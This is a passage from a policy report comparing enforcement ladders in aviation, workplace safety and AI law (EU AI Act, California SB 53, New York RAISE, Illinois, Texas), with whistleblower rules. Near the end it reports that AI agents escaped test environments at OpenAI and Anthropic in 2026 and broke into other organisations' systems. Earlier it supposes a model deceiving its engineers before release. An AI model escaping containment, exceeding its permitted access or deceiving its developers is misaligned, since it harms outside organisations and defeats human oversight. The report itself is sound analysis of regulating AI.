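The NRC plans to assess the effects by December 2028. In a September 2026 letter, senators asked whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its many reforms (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

### Aviation's switch to corrective action

In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told its inspectors to rely less on penalties. If an airline or pilot was willing and able to comply, the inspector could respond to most violations with counselling, training or an agreed change in procedures. Penalties remained for repeated, reckless or intentional violations. The FAA's *Compliance Program*, the agency's account of the policy, denies that this means "going easy on compliance". The FAA also wanted a more open exchange of safety data, so the policy was partly an attempt to influence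 culture.

Five years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA did not know whether the policy worked. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) reports that inspectors were increasingly using corrective action, but no office oversaw the programme as a whole. Of the eight FAA offices that enforced safety standards, three had started to evaluate its effects, two had yet to start and three had no plans to. Officials mostly believed the policy was working because they could think of good examples.

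FAA had not evaluated the old policy either; GAO (2004) found that the agency never checked whether its enforcement deterred violations. FAA therefore replaced one untested approach with another. It could have compared them properly by first introducing the new policy in a random selection of its field offices.

Since then FAA has created a council to oversee the programme, collected data centrally and completed annual assessments for four years. GAO closed its last recommendation after FAA sent it the evidence in May 2025. The closure shows that FAA now assesses the programme, but it is not independent evidence that the programme makes flying safer. FAA reported its results internally, and one of its goals is for airlines and others to correct the violations that inspectors find, a measure on which Boar's Head would have scored well.

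The Transportation Department inspector general's *Audit Reports* address the same weakness. They recommend that FAA require inspectors to confirm, before closing a case, that the airline made the correction and that it solved the problem. They also recommend clearer guidance on recurring violations. Without both, a policy of corrective action could fail as enforcement at Jarratt did.

### Do inspections prevent injuries?

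Workplace safety has better evidence on outcomes. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces randomly selected for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not selected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26%, according to a US Department of Labor review of the study. Sales, employment and firm survival did not detectably change.

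The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so employers could have produced the improvement by discouraging claims. This is less likely because claims for minor injuries are the easiest to suppress, and suppressing them would have raised the average cost of the remaining claims. The two estimates together imply that the average cost fell by about 18%.

The Department of Labor rates the evidence as only moderate. Levine and colleagues did not know the full list from which inspectors had drawn the workplaces, so they built a comparison group by matching. A later trial by the same three researchers, which Arnold Ventures funded and summarises, used a real lottery among 13,251 of the most dangerous American workplaces. Selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or about 0.8 injuries per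 inspection. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The true benefit therefore seems smaller than the first study suggested. But an inspection costs $3,400, which is probably worth spending to prevent even one serious injury.

In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (2016), Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues reviewed 43 studies selected from 11,947 references. They found strong evidence that inspections leading to a citation or penalty reduce injuries. The evidence on inspections without penalties was weaker and pointed to no effect. The possibility of an inspection was also less effective than an actual penalty, according to *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries* (2015), a summary by IWH, the Canadian institute that carried out the review.

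This comparison probably overstates the effect of penalties, because inspectors penalise workplaces where they find violations, and those workplaces have more to fix than ones where an inspection finds nothing wrong. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013) were also much less confident in an earlier review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*. They concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but that the effect of fines is uncertain, and they rated the evidence as low or very low in quality.

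The paper mills seemed to show the reverse, since a fine improved the behaviour of other mills in the state at least as much as the offender's. Both results may be right, because the mill managers were responding to an actual fine against another mill, while most employers face only a remote chance of inspection and may never hear about anyone else's penalty. AI developers are more like the mills.

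All these studies count injuries, which can fall at a factory because its managers came to care about safety or because an inspector made them put a guard on a saw. Both help workers, but only the first would protect them from a hazard the inspector had not noticed.

### What moves firms to comply

Nielsen and Parker examined attitudes and behaviour separately in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009). They used survey answers from large Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition and consumer regulator. They distinguished two ideas in Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, tit-for-tat and restorative justice. In restorative justice, the regulator treats the firm with respect and tries to repair the harm through dialogue.

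The study found little sign that the regulator played tit-for-tat. Where it did, there was slight evidence of better behaviour but none of better attitudes. Respectful treatment went with better attitudes but not with better behaviour. If these results hold more widely, escalating sanctions may improve compliance without changing a firm's values, and treating firms with respect may win goodwill but leave their conduct unchanged. But the firms reported their own attitudes and conduct, and those that already respected the law may have been more inclined to describe the regulator as fair. The findings also come from consumer law and may not apply to reactor safety.

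Penalties against other firms seem to work less dramatically than deterrence theory suggests. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed 233 American firms about environmental penalties in their industries. Only 42% could identify the major case the researchers had in mind, but 89% remembered some action against another firm. About 63% said they had done something about their own compliance after hearing of such a case. Most of these firms already meant to comply. News of a penalty reassured them that spending money on compliance was not foolish, and reminded them to check that their systems worked.

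This helps explain why fining one paper mill improved the others. It also suggests that enforcement can support an existing safety culture, because law-abiding managers lose heart if they see competitors getting away with violations. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether the 63% did anything substantial.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor compliance record.

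This complicates the case for a corrective window. Suppose Larch has ignored two warnings and, on the last day before a fine, promises to build a better incident-reporting system. The regulator should check the system several times before trusting it, because Larch made the promise under threat and has a poor record. Tamarack, which volunteered to fix its own reporting, is more likely to follow through. Short and Toffel measured compliance, not culture, but a company that keeps a promise when it could get away with breaking it at least shows one of the habits a safety culture requires.

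### Do penalties spoil good motives?

Critics worry that penalties replace a sense of duty with a calculation of whether compliance is worthwhile. The standard example comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups rose to about twice their earlier rate. When the centres abolished the fine 12 weeks later, parents did not go back to being punctual. They seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy, where before they had seen it as an imposition on the teachers.

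The fine was small, though, and didn't rise when a parent was late repeatedly. Under graduated enforcement, repeat violations bring heavier penalties, and the later ones express a disapproval that a small flat fee does not. The experiment is therefore better evidence against small, predictable penalties than against escalating ones. If a late incident report always costs Larch $5,000, its managers may come to treat the sum as a filing fee. The study also suggests that a regulator who sets such a penalty can't easily undo its effect by withdrawing it.

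Critics also cite Parker's *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), though its argument is somewhat different. Parker studied how Australia's competition regulator enforced the law against cartels. Fines large enough to deter price-fixing might have been more than firms could pay, so the regulator also tried to convince them that price-fixing was wrong. Many businesspeople disagreed and resented being treated as wrongdoers, and business used its political influence against the regulator. An agency in this position can either soften its message, which teaches firms nothing about right and wrong, or press on and risk losing the political support it needs. The trap therefore arises when society does not back the moral claim behind the law, whether or not penalties damage firms' motivation to comply. An AI regulator could fall into it if developers regard the risks as speculative and politicians agree.

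The more serious worry is that penalties will lead people to conceal problems, a concern INSAG-4 also raises about managers who punish errors. If Larch's engineers respond to penalties by describing their findings more vaguely, the company's safety record will appear to improve while its safety culture gets worse.

Defenders of penalties start from the fact that safety staff compete for time and money with people who want to launch products, and often lose. The mine safety directors who tipped off inspectors had already lost this kind of argument with head office, and Jarratt's former sanitation manager described losing one too. The plant's violation records can't have been much help, since none of the violations had cost the company a lot.

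Suppose Larch, a hypothetical AI developer, is deciding whether to delay a launch by a week to fix its monitoring, which would cost $2 million. The head of safety warns that launching without the fix carries a 10% risk of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is only $500,000, so Larch launches. If the possible fine were $30 million, the expected fine would be $3 million and Larch would delay. But both sides would still be discussing fines and not whether the model was dangerous, so critics of penalties could fairly say that nobody's values had changed. Defenders could reply that a company that repeatedly delays launches for safety reasons will promote different people and form different habits, even if it first did so to avoid fines. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

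A regulator can address much of the concern that enforcement encourages concealment by choosing carefully what to punish. It need not fine a developer for reporting a deceptive model, but it should fine one that fails to file the report, falsifies it or retaliates against the engineer who wrote it. The head of safety can then warn colleagues that concealment will be penalized, and engineers have no reason to keep quiet. But a developer could knowingly launch a dangerous model and escape punishment by reporting it promptly, so an honest report can't excuse everything.

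The most direct test of whether enforcement changes culture would be to survey a company's staff before and after a sanction and compare the change with that at similar companies. None of the studies above did this. There are only a dozen large AI developers, so a regulator could start now by having independent researchers interview engineers at all of them every year, with individual answers kept confidential and no penalty attached to the results. After the first major fine, it could check whether engineers at the fined company had become more or less willing to write down problems.

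## What enforcement steps do AI laws provide?

The European Commission can take nearly all the steps that Larch faced in the opening example, from an informal conversation to withdrawal of the model. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable models, but their officials can do little more than sue for a fine. The AI law in Texas guarantees a firm the chance to fix a violation and pay nothing, which none of the other laws does.

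### Europe's year without fines

The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

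These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The adjustment year creates different incentives from a guaranteed corrective window. A guaranteed window opens only when the regulator catches a firm, so the firm saves money by waiting to comply. The adjustment year ended on the same day for everyone, and a provider that had put off compliance could not count on a new deadline once the Commission noticed. The drawback was that the Commission could not use the Act to compel a provider to do anything during that year.

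The Commission's AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss with providers how to assess and reduce the risks of their models. In its online Q&A, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". It says they will continue after August 2026 and may intensify, and that the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

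Private conversation with a company corresponds to the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The weakness of this approach is that other companies learn little from it. According to Wilson Sonsini, several European bodies, including the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency, have called for strong enforcement of AI rules. The firm finds it hard to predict how the AI Office will respond.

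### From a question to a recall

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's formal powers as "designed to escalate in sequence". Suppose Larch sells its model in Europe and the AI Office doubts that Larch's monitoring works. Under *Article 91*, as the European Commission reproduces it, the Commission can demand Larch's documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. Larch could therefore be fined for a bad answer at the first formal step, whereas an American meat plant could collect noncompliance records for years without paying a fine.

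If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also test the model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedures and lets evaluators request access to the model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level of access that Larch's own employees have. The Commission can also make Larch switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

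The rule on logs makes it harder for a provider to behave well just for the inspection, as the paper mills could have done. Larch will know about the evaluation because it has to provide access, but it might not learn which tests its model faced. The evaluators may be outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission considers any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

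Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if the Commission finds a problem, it can request that Larch take the steps needed to comply with its basic duties. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that Larch restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

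Before asking a provider to take measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case by declaring that it has no further grounds for action. But the Commission does not have to hold the dialogue or accept the offer, so providers are not guaranteed a period in which to correct problems.

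*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access to its model or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. If Larch takes in €2 billion a year, it risks a fine of up to €60 million.

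Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. In setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but the court may raise, reduce or cancel it, and the risk of an increase should discourage weak appeals.

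The Act does not require the Commission to take these steps in order. A first violation can bring a fine without warning, and Article 93 lists withdrawal alongside milder measures, so the Commission can request it before imposing a fine. This is the range of options that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but the harshest steps strengthen the early dialogue only if providers believe the Commission will use them. The wording leaves a little doubt, because the Commission "requests" a withdrawal and Article 101 backs the request with a fine, so a very rich provider might consider refusing and paying the fine.

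Others can press the Commission to escalate enforcement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the Act, explains that a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers, and that a company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's provider. If a majority of the scientific panel backs an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The deadline makes it harder for the AI Office to ignore an alert, although it can still decide not to act.

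### Skipping steps and reopening cases

Regulation 2026/1755 took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained its powers. In an emergency, it allows the Commission to skip the whole sequence of enforcement steps and impose an interim measure, an urgent order made before a violation is finally established. The order can keep a model off the market. The Commission can issue it even before opening proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

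This partly answers the objection that retaliation in the next round comes too late when the first violation could do irreversible harm. But the Act may not cover a model that exists only inside the company. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If Larch's model deceived its engineers before release, Larch could argue that the Commission could not take any enforcement step.

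In an ordinary case, the Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The response can be up to 50 pages long, excluding evidence in annexes, and the Commission may ignore late submissions. This period is for contesting the findings rather than correcting problems. Larch could use the three weeks to fix its monitoring, and the Commission might then seek a smaller fine, but nothing in the regulation cancels the fine.

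The Commission can reopen a closed case for listed reasons, including when a provider breaks a binding commitment, a measure does not work, the decision was based on misleading information, or the risks from the model change significantly. At Jarratt, by contrast, enforcement went back to the lowest step with each new violation. Reopening lets the Commission continue the earlier case, provided that someone at the AI Office checks whether the fix worked.

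Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a measure the Commission "requested" but does not mention breaking a commitment the provider volunteered, which may leave a gap. The Commission could reopen the case and fine the underlying violation, or argue that the broken commitment itself infringes the Act. Larch's lawyers would probably contest the second argument.

A provider is unlikely to escape a fine by delaying. The Commission has five years to impose one, and for a continuing violation that period starts only when the violation stops. An information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. Larch could still gain by postponing the cost of a repair, but a longer violation can lead to a larger fine.

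### National authorities and AI systems

The AI Act treats a model differently from the systems that companies build with it, such as a program that screens job applicants. National authorities supervise most of those systems, and they follow a more rigid sequence of enforcement steps than the one for models.

Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, an authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days and may be shorter under other EU product law. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its country, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then tells the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects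 within three months, or 30 days for practices the Act prohibits outright, the measure counts as justified.

An authority that has found a dangerous violation under Article 79 must escalate if the company offers only promises, a requirement FSIS never faced at Jarratt. The authority still decides whether a company's repair is adequate, so a reluctant official could avoid escalating by accepting a poor one.

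The European Commission's *Article 83* provides a similar two-step procedure for paperwork. If a high-risk system lacks its safety marking, its entry in the EU database or its technical documentation, the authority sets a deadline for fixing the problem. If the problem persists, the authority restricts the system or removes it from the market.

Neither procedure promises that a company which meets the deadline will escape a fine. Fines come under Article 99, which the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives in its original and amended wording. Member states write their own rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Some countries could therefore build a full pyramid while others rely mostly on fines. The Act sets these maximum fines, in each case whichever figure is higher, with lower limits for small firms:

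- €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation
- €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false, incomplete or misleading information

These maximums form a scale based on the type of offence. The company's conduct affects whether an authority fines it and how much, because the authority has to consider how far the company cooperated, whether it reported the violation itself, whether it acted intentionally and what it gained financially. Considering financial gain lets an authority take back the money a company saved by not complying, as the EPA does.

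Many of these steps have little to enforce yet. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and lifts. Each postponement gives companies more time to prepare, but they may also conclude that deadlines in AI law can move.

### Three American laws with few steps

If Larch missed its 15-day reporting deadline under California's actual law, there would be one enforcement step instead of the six in the opening example. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) allows the state's attorney general to sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law provides no formal warning, no period to correct the violation and no power to order a model off the market. An official could still call Larch before suing, but would not have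 to.

A developer can incur this penalty by failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about its risks, failing to report an incident or breaking its safety framework, which it writes itself. If Larch promised not to launch a model until outside experts had tested its monitoring, the attorney general could fine it for breaking that promise. Larch could instead promise only to "consider" outside testing. The law therefore punishes a company that makes a clear commitment and breaks it more readily than one that commits to very little.

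New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's law. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

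The Act also creates an office within New York's financial regulator. Every two years, large frontier developers must file a statement with the office identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. They must also pay for the office's work. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information, without going to court. An official might well use a fine of that size even if they would hesitate to recommend a million-dollar lawsuit. But the fine applies only to this statement, so the office can't use it against a late incident report or poor monitoring.

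Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act sets the same $1 million and $3 million limits, 72-hour deadline and $1,000 a day for a missing company statement.

Illinois adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements on safety frameworks and disclosure, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An audit could work as a written warning, because the company could no longer claim it didn't know about a fault. It also makes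 violations more likely to be detected, which the penalty provisions in California and New York don't do. Illinois can fine a company for skipping the audit, but a bad report doesn't oblige the attorney general to act.

The penalties in all three states look small beside the cost of delay. Suppose Larch's framework promises working monitoring before a launch, and fixing the monitoring would delay the launch by a week and cost $2 million. Under the simple deterrence condition, p × F ≥ c, a $1 million fine can't outweigh that cost even if the attorney general is certain to catch and sue Larch. The fine for a later violation in New York or Illinois can reach $3 million, so Larch would comply if it expected at least a two-thirds chance of the full penalty. With a European maximum of €60 million, a one-in-thirty chance would be enough, treating a euro as a dollar.

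The American penalties could be higher if one episode counts as several violations. Larch might face three penalties if it broke its framework, misled the public about it and failed to report the resulting incident. The New York and Illinois laws don't define a "subsequent" violation, so a court could apply the $3 million limit to Larch's second breach in the same episode, or only to breaches after a first judgment. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which may worry a company more than the fine.

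Legislators had considered larger penalties. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a copy of the legislature's analysis. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), a superseded version of the RAISE Act, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A one-in-five chance of a $10 million penalty would have persuaded Larch to delay. The superseded version also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order that can stop or compel conduct. The amended penalty section lists only monetary penalties, though the attorney general may still be able to seek such an order under general state law.

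### Repeat fines without a watch list

New York and Illinois allow larger fines for repeat violations, which resembles the escalation that Blundell and colleagues studied in American air pollution enforcement. The fines also rise by a similar multiple. But polluters classed as high-priority violators faced more frequent fines and inspections as well, whereas neither state increases scrutiny of a developer after its first violation.

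Neither law lets a developer regain good standing, which is the main incentive for watched firms in Harrington's model. A developer that violates the RAISE Act in 2027 appears to face the higher penalty limit indefinitely, however well it behaves. The higher limit gives it a reason to avoid a second violation, but the developer isn't rewarded for keeping a clean record afterward.

The attorneys general can add some of the graduated steps that the laws lack. They can warn a company, drop a case if the company fixes the problem properly, and seek the maximum fine from one that stalls. But companies also need to know how officials will use this discretion. New York's new office, which reviews incident reports and can pass them to the attorney general, could publish the conditions under which it will refer a case, such as three late reports in a year. This would cost almost nothing and would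 bring the system of fines closer to graduated enforcement.

### Where the law guarantees time for repairs

The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103* (2024) includes a corrective window for social media companies. A company has 30 days after notice of a violation to fix the problem, and it faces no penalty if it verifiably does so. The RAISE Act, also a New York law, has no such clause, and neither do SB 53 and SB 315. A window would make little sense for some of their duties. If Larch reports an incident 40 days late, for example, it can't undo the delay.

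Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers harmful uses of AI rather than the safety frameworks of frontier developers. For example, it forbids developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging suicide or crime. The attorney general must notify a suspected violator in writing and wait 60 days before suing, and can't sue if the firm fixes the violation in that time.

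Besides stopping the violation, the firm must send a written statement that it has fixed it, documents showing how, and confirmation that it has changed its internal policies to prevent another. Boar's Head never had to explain why its violations kept recurring, and the Texas requirement at least prompts firms to consider that question. A firm that breaches its statement owes $10,000 to $12,000 per violation, the same as for a curable violation it didn't fix. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

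A firm can use the cure period again for a different violation, so it is more generous than the one in the earlier example, where waiting to be caught was already cheaper than complying. It also fits poorly with a law about intent, because a company that deliberately builds a harmful system can profit from it until the attorney general sends a notice, and then stop. The separate category of incurable violations limits this problem if courts interpret it broadly.

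Like the Texas law, Colorado's SB 26-189 (2026) gives companies time to correct a violation. Under both laws, the outcome therefore depends partly on what a company does after it learns of the violation.

The table compares the other laws. "Ladder" means that the official response depends on how the firm behaves after a violation.

| Law | Steps before a fine | Maximum fine | Power over the product | Guaranteed corrective window | Type |
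|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (Articles 91 to 93 and 101) | Dialogue, information request, evaluation and requested measures, all optional | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; interim measures | No | Ladder, at the Commission's discretion |
| EU AI Act, AI systems (Articles 79, 83 and 99) | Order to correct, within 15 working days if the system is dangerous; warnings where national law allows | 7% of turnover or €35 million for the worst offences | Restriction, ban, withdrawal or recall | No; repair may reduce a fine | Ladder for the product, penalty scale for fines |
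| California SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation | None | No | Single sanction |
| New York RAISE Act | None, except notice and a hearing over company statements | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the penalty section | No | Scale of repeat fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | None, except notice and a hearing over company statements; annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the penalty section | No | Scale of repeat fines |
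| Texas AI law | Written notice and 60 days | $200,000 per incurable violation, or $40,000 a day | Court injunction against further violations | Yes, 60 days | Short ladder |

The Texas law ties penalties most directly to a firm's conduct, but it may deter first violations least, so graduated enforcement is not automatically better than a simple fine. The European system for general-purpose models comes closest to responsive regulation, because the Commission can choose whether to penalize a cooperative firm.

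### Risk culture and whistleblowers

No AI law in the table fines a company for having a poor safety culture. Europe comes closest through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories whose models pose systemic risk must assign clear responsibility for that risk, provide adequate resources, have "a strong risk culture" and protect whistleblowers.

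The Code's Measure 8.3 lists signs of such a culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, who can challenge decisions about risk. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks are independent enough to be honest. Anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. Staff use the internal reporting channels, managers act on the reports, and the company doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

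This list resembles the questions that the nuclear experts wrote after Chernobyl, and it is about habits more than documents. But its items are examples, not separate duties, and the company gathers most of the evidence itself, partly through surveys that frightened staff may not answer honestly. The AI Office could ask for the full survey results and a sample of the concerns staff raised, then check what managers did about each. Article 91 probably gives it that power where it needs the information to assess compliance.

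The Code is only loosely linked to the enforcement ladder. Breaking the Code does not automatically break the Act, because a provider may show compliance in other ways. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though Article 101 doesn't specify how much they count. The Future of Life Institute quotes Commission guidelines under which signatories can expect more trust, with enforcement focused on whether they follow the Code. Signatories resemble Harrington's group in good standing, except that a company can join by making a promise instead of building a record. If close monitoring helps companies keep such promises, as Short and Toffel found, trust that leads to less monitoring could make signatories less likely to keep theirs.

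California takes a narrower approach, protecting the people who report problems. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing an employee who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Larch's tipster would have this protection only if their job involved assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protection before passing it.

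A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make other employees afraid to report problems. The American nuclear regulator sends a "chilling effect letter" over the same concern. In California, the law's $1 million penalty does not cover retaliation, so enforcement depends heavily on an employee being willing to sue a powerful employer.

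Large frontier developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report and share reports with directors at least quarterly. The company need not share a report with a director accused in it. These rules could influence culture more than a fine would, because people who can delay a launch would learn about problems, but directors might not read the quarterly summaries. Illinois adopted largely the same rules and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency.

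The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on general employment law. This omission matters more because the Act also provides no audits. If a developer hid an incident from New York's new office, the office would probably need an insider to find out.

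## How have regulators used these steps against AI developers, and how did the developers respond?

Regulators got their first serious cases in the summer of 2026. AI agents (models that use software tools and act with little human direction) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' computers. The largest break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The European Commission responded with questions, and California's attorney general eventually went to court. The US Commerce Department had already used the most severe step in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

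### Brussels starts with questions

The Commission's AI Office relied on dialogue for a year before it could enforce the AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls the office's approach in that period "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so this is the companies' view.

The office gained its powers on Sunday 2 August and first used them about three weeks later. Mätzler gives the date as Monday 24 August, while the summary of Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives 29 August. The later date can't be right, because on 26 August Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its powers that week, which fits 24 August. The 29th seems to be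 the day Virkkunen confirmed the requests again, as the body of Huxiu's article suggests.

The Commission sent two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. According to Euractiv, these companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright.

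The copyright letters are a good example of responsive regulation. The Commission asked informally, waited, and then sent a formal demand to the companies that had not cooperated. A company that ignores the demand can expect another, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Virkkunen also said that the safety questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. If cooperation spared those companies a formal request, they got the kind of reward that makes cooperation worthwhile in Scholz's model. But the Commission did not publish a list of recipients, so other developers can't tell which companies were spared or what they did to earn it.

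Few people are available to read the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models, which is only part of the AI Office, has 36 staff, or about one for each company that received a copyright letter. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reduce the amount of searching these officials have to do. National authorities were even less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

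Gao also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so Benifei may have been objecting to the timing.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for more detail about the break-ins themselves, including whether the agents had reached any organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had received replies from both companies and were assessing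 them. Four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission was still on the first formal step and had not publicly accused anyone of a violation.

The law may prevent much further action, because the break-ins happened during tests and the Act's exemption for research before release may cover them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers doubted the Act applied. According to Huxiu's article, the argument is that the duties to assess risks and report incidents fall on a "provider", and a company becomes a model's provider by placing it on the market, so a model that never left the laboratory has no provider. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

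The outcome may depend on which models escaped. Stan writes that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the Commission could ask whether it had done so. The exemption would be a stronger defence for a model that OpenAI had never released. California's complaint describes the models as "experimental versions", which may favour OpenAI.

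### California goes to court

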